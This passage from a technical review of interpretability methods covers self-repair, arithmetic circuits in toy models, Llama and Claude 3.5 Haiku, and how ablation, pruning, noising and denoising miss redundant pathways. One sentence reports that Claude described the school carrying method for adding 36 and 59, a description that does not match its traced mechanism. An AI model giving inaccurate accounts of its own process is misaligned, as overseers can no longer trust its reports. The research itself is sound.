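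So the dose law is compatible with backups in the functional sense. It mainly undercuts the idea that they stay inactive until something breaks. The backups' gradual response in GPT-2 small had already weakened that idea, and Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated.

They propose the iterative inference hypothesis, which explains self-repair without dedicated backups or dedicated opponents. Many layers may each reduce whatever error remains in the model's current estimate of the answer, so a head does more when more error is left. In support, they fed a head's own output back into its input and found that some heads wrote less in proportion to the amount added. The hypothesis fits the later stages of the IOI task better than the earlier ones, since they saw no sign that previous-token or induction heads undergo self-repair.

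It is unclear whether self-repair in Chinchilla comes from recruited backups or standing opposition. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 gained influence. Layer 20 could be acting as a backup, but they did not vary the size of the intervention or look at the heads inside the layer.

### A threshold or a line

The two readings predict different curves for a component's contribution as the core's signal is reduced in increasing doses. If the component switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay at its resting value over a range of doses and then rise. If it responds to a standing coupling, its contribution should start to change with the first small reduction. These curves are close to the two functions in McGrath and colleagues' toy model. A series of doses can distinguish them, but a single ablation cannot.

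Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at λ = +1, 0 and −1 and then measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in the average response, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones and a curve through the same three points had only about a sixth of the line's squared error. Past λ = −1, outside the range of activations that the two statements produce, most responses flatten and the law no longer holds. Many smooth systems look linear over a short enough range, as Garg and Beck (2026) found in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* for models recovering from corrupted prompts.

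The choice of units is a more serious limit. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output makes words such as "true", "false" or "wrong" more or less likely, so the 52 to 16 split cannot be generalised to the whole model. They also studied only one task besides IOI and read the answer at one token. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and active only after an ablation. Such a component would contradict the general claim.

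Averaging could also hide abrupt switching. Each point on their curves is a mean over several hundred pairs of prompts, so if a neuron switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, the mean would still rise smoothly. The same applies to the gradual response that Gong and colleagues measured. A more decisive experiment would choose units by how much they compensate, regardless of which words they affect, then lower the core's signal in small steps and plot each prompt separately. A response that stayed flat and then jumped would suggest recruitment, while one that changed steadily from the first step would suggest a standing coupling.

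## Arithmetic done by several pathways at once

Arithmetic is an easier case than self-repair because several pathways are active in the intact model and handle different parts of the computation, so researchers can see them without ablating anything. Researchers have more trouble deciding whether these pathways count as separate circuits, and noticing a pathway made up of many small contributions.

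### Clock and pizza

The smallest examples are networks that learn only modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two different algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

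The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1), so it has to combine them by multiplication, as in the school formula for the cosine of a sum:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

The matching formula for the sine gives 0.50, and (0.87, 0.50) is the point at 30°. Attention makes this kind of multiplication possible.

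The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network can find this line using only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily.

The drawback is that the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers lies close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For exactly opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4 or 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre itself and the answer is lost. The difference appears in the logit that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c for the sum a + b, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

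clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3, the extra factor is |cos 105°| = 0.26, so the right answer scores only 0.03 higher than its neighbours, compared with 0.13 under the clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues' network with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm, and the one with constant attention used the pizza algorithm. Each network had several circles, which arrange the same numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right and the clock network got 100%. The pizza network thus runs several faulty copies of one algorithm and adds up their logits, so the copies compensate for each other's errors.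 Zhong and colleagues also report networks that run different algorithms in parallel, but this experiment demonstrates only copies of the same one.

Each of the pizza network's three main circles had a companion circle, on which pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circle became neighbours. This arrangement suited the companions to the pairs that the main circles handled poorly. However, the companions had little effect on the final answer, and on their own they got only 16.7% of the sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to make up for the main circles' weakness and then shrank. Visible structure in a network's weights is therefore weak evidence of a working second pathway.

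*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the two algorithms are. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. For example, a number below 12 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4 must be 7. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, one cluster of neurons raises the logits of answers spaced about four apart. Other clusters use other spacings, and the correct answer is the one they all raise. On this account, the clock and the pizza belong to one family, but several clusters still contribute to each answer.

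### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model learns addition only as a by-product of predicting text. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published two companion papers on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours.

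Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million units called features, and only a few hundred are active at any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, plus error nodes for what the substitute fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.

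The graph for "36+59=" has two main branches, with these features:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | about 30; about 59 | ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Preparing to add | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | sum near 92 | sum ends in 5 |

Neither result is the answer, but together they determine it. The numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. A rough estimate is therefore enough, as long as it is off by less than five. (Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a third branch of intermediate precision, which also estimates the size.)

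The lookup stage is necessary because a feature responds only when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot pick out only the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the digits. The model has in effect memorised the table for adding single digits and uses it as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, but this does not match the graph.

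To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features in the real model, setting each to the negative of its usual value. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit branch but left the size branch mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91. The tens digit stayed 9 both times, as expected if the two branches are separate. The new last digits are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to itself, but by the same logic the other test should have given 92, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Reversing the rough-size features instead suppressed the size branch and left the last-digit features alone.

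These tests are less independent of the graph than they look. The researchers held attention at its original values and fixed the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which limited how much one branch could respond to damage in the other. They also acknowledge that these experiments almost automatically confirm the direct link from one feature to the next, and they regard the effect on the model's answer as the best evidence. Reversing features is also a stronger intervention than ablating them, which would only set them to zero. The answer 98 therefore shows that the size estimate can survive a disturbance of the last-digit branch, but the model might answer differently if that branch were simply missing.

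The last-digit branch also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in a list of academic references, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

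### A bag of heuristics

Anthropic's account builds on earlier work on open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit of a few attention heads, which bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and many MLPs, which compute the answer. In the 8B model, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. They then found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for accurate answers.

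Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, as do other neurons that respond to different properties of the problem. Together, these small increases raise the logit of 158 more than that of any other number, though no single neuron finds the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the neurons' contributions add up in no particular order.

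An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one kind of rule. A neuron matched a rule when the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. The researchers also ablated all the neurons behind one rule at a time and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy fell on the problems that fit, by amounts that varied from rule to rule. The important neurons also differed between operations. Roughly 45% of those for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division were important for that operation only.

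Ameisen and colleagues largely confirm this account for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but find more order in it. They suggest the name "graph of heuristics" because the features build on one another, from properties of the two numbers to properties of their sum. They also compare their results with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a version of the clock algorithm in language models, with separate calculations for different moduli. The two descriptions overlap, because a last digit is a remainder modulo 10. But Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which the clock algorithm's circles cannot describe.

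A more recent study asked whether models use the same neurons when a problem is written in words. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 open models the same additions and subtractions in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. For each format they used gradient-based scores to pick the top 1% of MLP neurons, then measured how far the sets overlapped:

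| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two sets share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The accuracy figures count against treating the low overlap as evidence of a separate circuit for number words. The models usually fail on number words, and when they succeed they tend to rely more on the neurons they use for digits. Problems that hardly engaged those neurons almost always got a wrong answer, so if there is a separate route for words, it does not work well by itself. De Varda and colleagues add that they identified only which neurons the models use, not what algorithm those neurons carry out, so their results cannot show whether the size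 and last-digit branches carry over to words together or separately.

### What pruning leaves out

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before they try to read it. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edge weights, then the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

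B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. Then they rank the remaining edges and keep enough for about 98% of what is left. The discarded nodes therefore held roughly a fifth of the influence. In return, the graph has about a tenth as many nodes and one five-hundredth as many edges. The researchers chose both cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary.

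The table shows the effect of the node cut-off for one prompt, in which a smaller model completes an acronym. The last column gives a score called completeness, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, weighted towards the important nodes. This score is unrelated to the completeness test in the IOI study.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
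| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving the cut-off from 95% to 80% removes 181 nodes and lowers the score by 0.17, or less than 0.001 per node. The 55 remaining nodes account for about 0.013 each. Each discarded node is negligible, but together they account for a noticeable share of the score.

Pruning ranks nodes one at a time, so it can remove an entire pathway made of many weak features. If one pathway in a graph has four features with 20% of the influence each, and another has twenty features with 1% each, the four strong features reach the 80% cut-off by themselves. Pruning then removes all twenty weak features, although together they have as much influence as one of the strong ones. The researchers group similar features only after pruning, when the weak pathway is already gone. Cut-offs in ablation-based discovery drop small contributions in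 the same way.

Circuits built from the model's own neurons have no error nodes, but the neurons are still chosen by ranking. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits in Llama 3.1 8B from the neurons with the highest attribution scores. They then ablated each circuit and measured how much of the behaviour the rest of the model could still produce. On a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it. This is good evidence against a spare pathway that can work alone, even one whose parts are individually weak. The test would miss a pathway that depends on some of those 200 neurons, because ablating them would disable it too.

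Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Because the method's graphs treat attention as fixed, they cannot show why the model attends where it does.

The graphs have two further limits that matter particularly for finding secondary circuits. They show only active features, so they omit a backup pathway that is inactive in the intact model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. A feature can also write to many layers, which merges similar computations in successive layers into one feature. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can make duplicated steps look like a single step.

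### One circuit or several

Lindsey and colleagues call the two branches of addition separate circuits, while Ameisen and colleagues mostly call them paths. In practice, researchers can treat two pathways as separate if removing one leaves the other still computing its part of the answer.

The two branches in Haiku meet this criterion reasonably well, given the limits of the reversal tests. They also stay separate from the point where the model reads the numbers until just before the final answer. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small meet it only at the last step, because damaging the earlier heads disables both. The circles in the pizza network meet it more fully than either, because each circle produces complete answers, although many of those answers are wrong.

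On its own, however, this criterion is too broad. Many of the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics would still raise the same logits if a neighbouring neuron were removed, and nobody would want to call each one a circuit. It makes more sense to reserve the word for a chain of steps from the input to an identifiable result. The last-digit branch qualifies, and the model's reuse of it to work out the dates of journal volumes is a further reason to treat it as a unit.

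The number of circuits also depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the behaviour. Haiku has one circuit for giving the correct sum, made of two parallel parts that are both needed. The circuit for getting just the last digit right doesn't include the size branch.

The choice of metric can determine which pathway a search finds, without the researcher noticing. Suppose the metric is the logit of 95 minus the logit of 96. A feature for "sum near 92" should raise both logits by similar amounts, so its contribution largely cancels and the search finds mainly the last-digit branch. If the wrong answer is 45 instead, the last-digit features cancel and the search finds mainly the size branch. Either search could return a faithful circuit yet miss a pathway that is fully active in the intact model.

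## Removing one component at a time: why redundant paths drop out

Even with a well-chosen metric, a search that changes one component at a time can miss a pathway, as in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model with two identical circuits. Researchers later worked out exactly when this happens and which tests avoid it.

### Three kinds of gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, break a circuit down into gates. A gate consists of a receiving component B and the components that feed into it, here A1 and A2. In an AND gate, B works only if both inputs are intact. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input supplies a share of B's effect. These are the outputs when each input is either intact or corrupted:

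| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| corrupted | intact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| intact | corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duplicate pathways form an OR gate, and additive pathways form an ADDER gate. With an AND gate, the behaviour needs both inputs, so they are not alternatives.

A single neuron can act as any of these gates. Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each output 1 and a neuron receives their sum, x. ReLU, a function commonly used in neurons, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With ReLU(x − 1), the neuron is an AND gate, because its output is 1 when x is 2 but 0 when x is 1. With 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it is an OR gate, because its output is already at its maximum when x is 1. A component that saturates in this way can therefore act as an OR gate without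 a separate backup mechanism.

### Noising and denoising

Noising starts from the top row of the table, with everything intact, and corrupts one input. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one input. Each test therefore measures a different change:

| Gate | Noising: corrupt one input | Denoising: restore one input | Corrupt both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
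| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the OR gate, the output is 1 with both paths intact, 1 when only one is removed, and 0 when both are removed. Removing either path alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction effect is also 1. A researcher who corrupts one path at a time will measure no effect from either, even though the two paths together account for the entire behaviour.

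Denoising has the opposite weakness. If both inputs to an AND gate are corrupted, restoring one achieves nothing while the other stays corrupted.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* had already traced the difference between noising and denoising to AND and OR structures. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

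Most circuit discovery uses noising, so it tends to lose redundant paths. The usual goals of faithfulness and small size make this worse, because the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate, leaving out the duplicates.

### ACDC on an OR gate

ACDC, the pruning algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, tests the edges in turn, and each edge it removes stays removed. The example below shows how it would proceed on the OR gate with a cut-off of 0.05. For simplicity, the example measures the change in the output directly instead of using KL divergence.

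1. Both paths are intact, and the output is 1.
2. ACDC corrupts the edge from A1. The output is still 1, so the change is 0, which is below the cut-off. ACDC removes the edge permanently.
3. ACDC corrupts the edge from A2. With A1 already gone, the output falls to 0. The change is 1, so ACDC keeps the edge.
4. The finished circuit contains A2 alone.

If ACDC tests A2 first, the finished circuit contains only A1. With ten interchangeable paths, it removes the first nine it tests and keeps the tenth. Conmy and colleagues tested inputs from later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. When paths are interchangeable, this order makes ACDC more likely to keep those from early layers and low-numbered heads, for reasons unrelated to how the model uses them.

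The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful, so a faithfulness test can't reveal that anything is missing. A method that scores every edge once in the intact model does worse, because it gives both edges a score of 0 and drops them. That circuit fails the faithfulness test, which at least alerts the researcher to a problem. In the NeurIPS version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues analysed the toy OR gate and found that ACDC kept one head, while a gradient-based method kept neither.

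ACDC can also drop components that work against the behaviour. It did not recover the negative name movers in the IOI circuit when the metric was logit difference, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when the metric was KL divergence.

### Losing a small pathway without redundancy

A search can also lose a pathway that nothing else can replace, just as pruning an attribution graph can remove many weak features at once. Suppose an ADDER gate outputs 1.0. One path supplies 0.8, and ten edges from a second pathway supply 0.02 each. The cut-off is again 0.05.

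Removing any one of the ten edges lowers the output by 0.02, which is below the cut-off, so the search drops all ten. This removes a real pathway that supplies a fifth of the output. The remaining circuit has an output of 0.8, so its faithfulness is 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%, which is enough to pass the usual test.

Unlike in the OR gate, the effects measured one edge at a time are accurate here. They sum to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and removing all ten edges together also has an effect of 0.2, so there is no interaction effect. The only sign of the second pathway is the missing 20%, which is within the test's tolerance. Raising the standard to 95% would return at least eight of the ten edges to the circuit, but it would not show that they form a single pathway.

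With KL divergence, the outcome again depends partly on the order in which edges are tested. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so if all ten edges push the logits in the same direction, removing the tenth adds about 19 times as much divergence as removing the first. ACDC might therefore keep the last few edges it tests, but a method that ranks the edges only once doesn't account for this growth.

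Noising therefore recovers a complete ADDER gate only when every share is larger than the cut-off. In Chen and colleagues' toy ADDER gate, the shares were 1 and 1.5.

### Combining the two tests

Chen and colleagues propose running both tests and combining the results. They adapt three search methods: ACDC; EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients; and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. For ACDC, they add the increase in KL divergence from corrupting an edge in a clean run to the increase from restoring it in a corrupted run, and compare the total with the threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For EdgePruning, they learn two sets of edge weights separately and average them. The combined search takes at most twice as much computation as the original.

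To label the gates, they compare a circuit found by noising with one of the same size found by denoising. Edges only in the noising circuit count as AND, edges only in the denoising circuit as OR, and edges in both as ADDER. They then checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. The figures are the component's effect on the output, in KL divergence:

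| Gate | Both edges kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The pattern's match with the truth tables is weaker confirmation than it seems. Chen and colleagues labelled edges as OR because noising had missed them, so removing one was bound to have little effect. A component that has lost both its clean inputs also cannot affect the result. The 0.28 is the informative figure, because it is evidence that edges with almost no separate effect can together matter about half as much as those of an AND gate.

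The main experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, continuing a range of years with a later year, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". To measure completeness, Chen and colleagues removed the whole circuit from the model and checked how well the rest performed, which is a simpler test than the one in the IOI study. Lower accuracy means that the circuit had captured more of what the model uses. These are the results on IOI for circuits of 1,000 edges:

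| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EdgePruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The combined search gives the most complete circuits, although denoising alone provides most of the gain. The benefit is largest for EAP. With 5,000 edges, removing the circuit EAP found with noising left an accuracy of 0.29, while removing the one it found with the combined search left 0.09. Repeated runs of the combined search also agreed more closely than repeated runs with noising alone.

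Denoising alone produced the least faithful circuits, as expected, because it misses parts of AND gates. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to show directly that their circuits are superior without a significant gain in faithfulness. Their theory predicts little gain, because adding a redundant path does not make a circuit more faithful if the circuit already works without it.

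The added path matters more when someone wants to remove a behaviour. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses and then removed it. The model's accuracy in giving those responses fell from 93% to 29% when they removed the circuit found by the original EAP, to 31% with EdgePruning's circuit, and to 13% with the combined method's circuit.

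### How common each gate is

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depend heavily on the search method. In circuits of 1,000 edges for IOI, each type made up between 26% and 43% of the edges that ACDC kept. With EdgePruning, about 60% were ADDER edges and only 17% were OR edges. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning favours edges with a large individual effect, and the edges of an AND or OR gate split that gate's effect. We therefore cannot use these proportions to measure how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains. Across methods and tasks, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

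Chen and colleagues compared the ACDC gates with the known roles of the IOI heads and found that AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs both the duplicate-token heads and the previous-token heads. OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. This evidence suggests that the redundancy is mostly between similar heads a few layers apart, rather than between two complete routes from the input to the answer.

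The classification has no category for XOR gates, which are active only when exactly one input is active. Chen and colleagues also assume that the receiving component feeds directly into the output, with no gates in between. The greedy search can miss OR gates that lie beneath an AND gate. And if the noising and denoising circuits differ greatly in size, the method misclassifies ADDER edges as AND or OR edges.

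### What a patching score contains

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates, so a measure that varies by degree is useful. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) provides one by showing that every noising score includes the component's interaction with the rest of the model.

Take a component M and call everything that bypasses it R. Y(M, R) is the output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The two tests then measure:

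noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Both compare a clean M with a corrupted M, but R is clean in the first test and corrupted in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

interaction term = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

It follows that:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction term

In a model with only two components, A1 is M and A2 is R, and the gates give:

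| Gate | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A negative interaction term hides a component that could produce the behaviour by itself. A positive term inflates the scores. For example, removing either input to an AND gate eliminates the whole output, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although removing both has an effect of only 1.

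The interaction effect of a joint ablation uses the same four outputs with the signs reversed:

joint effect = noising effect of A1 + noising effect of A2 + interaction effect

For the OR gate, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. A positive interaction effect means the two components overlap, and a negative one means they depend on each other. With more than two components, the formula has a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on, and the scores of single heads include none of these terms.

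Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an overlap of this kind in GPT-2 small on the task with years. Replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP with an average lowered their measure of performance by 0.374, and doing the same for layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both outputs lowered it by 1.107, or 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Nobody had noticed the overlap because the original study of this circuit did not include joint ablations.

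The size of the interaction term depends on the prompts as well as the model:

interaction term = δ_Mᵀ H δ_R

Here δ_M and δ_R are the changes in M and R between the clean and corrupted prompts, and H measures the average curvature of everything downstream. If the two prompts are very similar, the changes are small and so is the interaction. If everything downstream is linear, H is zero and the effects add.

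Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking attention heads twice, once by noising and once by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were nearly identical on a verb-agreement task in which the prompts differ by one word (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

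Researchers compiled 129 small networks from known programs to test circuit discovery methods, and in 99 of them the interaction term was zero everywhere. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without having to handle redundancy.

### The IOI heads scored both ways

To see which heads each test misses, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. The table shows the effects on the logit difference for some of the heads, with their rank out of 144 in brackets:

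| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | backup | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | backup | +0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |

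A search based on noising scores can underrate part of the main circuit as well as the backups. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but its noising effect is only about a ninth as large. Corrupting 9.6, another name mover, raises the logit difference, so a researcher relying on noising would conclude that this head harms the task. Self-repair would produce this pattern.

The earlier stages show the opposite distortion. The S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads depend on one another, so adding up their individual noising effects counts much of the same damage several times. The effects of these thirteen heads sum to 7.1, but corrupting all 144 heads at once lowers the logit difference by only 3.7.

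Larger groups of heads interact too. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which is more than corrupting every head in the model does. Whether the 118 heads outside the circuit help or harm depends on the circuit's state. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted.

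### Why the obvious remedies fail

Switching from noising to denoising removes the interaction term but misses most of the circuit's early heads. The circuit has 26 heads. All nine of its duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt with no repeated name still leaves the later heads without the other signals they need.

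Another option is to choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one. If it only swaps the two names, the interaction terms shrink and the rankings by noising and denoising largely agree, with a correlation of 0.92. But they agree because both now leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which ranked second by noising with unrelated names. These heads probably drop out because the swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same place, so the position signal they help provide does not change.

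Adding the noising and denoising scores, as Chen and colleagues do, would catch both 9.9 and 5.5. It would still miss a backup that is inactive in the intact model, because denoising copies a component's activation from a clean run, where an inactive backup has nothing useful to copy. Backup head 11.2, for example, scores −0.36 on both tests because it favours the wrong name in the intact model. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, its noising effect rose to +0.24, meaning that it now helped the model choose the right name.

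Ablating components together can reveal this change, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every component added. Wang and colleagues didn't have to search these combinations because they already knew what the name movers did and could ablate them as a group. Gong and colleagues ablated a known group and then scored every component again. This avoids most of the combinations but requires a known group to start from.

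Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction terms to decide which joint ablations to try, but their own results show that this guide can be unreliable. The four backups that resemble name movers all have negative interaction terms, which suggests that they overlap with the name movers. Yet for three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), ablating the name movers changed the noising effect by less than 0.02, so something else in the model must be responsible for most of their negative terms.

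Head 11.2 had an interaction term very close to zero, so this test would have given no reason to investigate it. But it responded more strongly than any other backup to the loss of the name movers, and it accounted for more than half of the total increase in noising effects across the eight backups. An interaction term compares a component's effect when the rest of the model is clean with its effect when the rest is corrupted. Neither state matches the one in which only the name movers have failed.

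## Gradient-based scores and the components they underrate

Researchers can compute gradient-based scores without running the model separately for every component. Like exact patching, these scores can underrate redundant components, and they introduce errors of their own.

### One backward pass for every component

This can save billions of runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion components in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a single 1,024-token prompt, treating every neuron at every token position as a component. Exact patching would need a separate run for each.

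Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. The gradient of a metric at an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. The method assumes that this rate holds all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

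If an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to it is 0.5, the estimated effect of corrupting it on the logit difference is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activations for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v:

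estimated effect = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) × gradient at the input to v

One backward pass is still enough because the input to v is the sum of what arrives through its incoming edges, so a small change has the same effect whichever edge it comes through.

On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. But in a small model that completes documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27). A search can do well with rough scores because it only has to rank the important edges above the rest.

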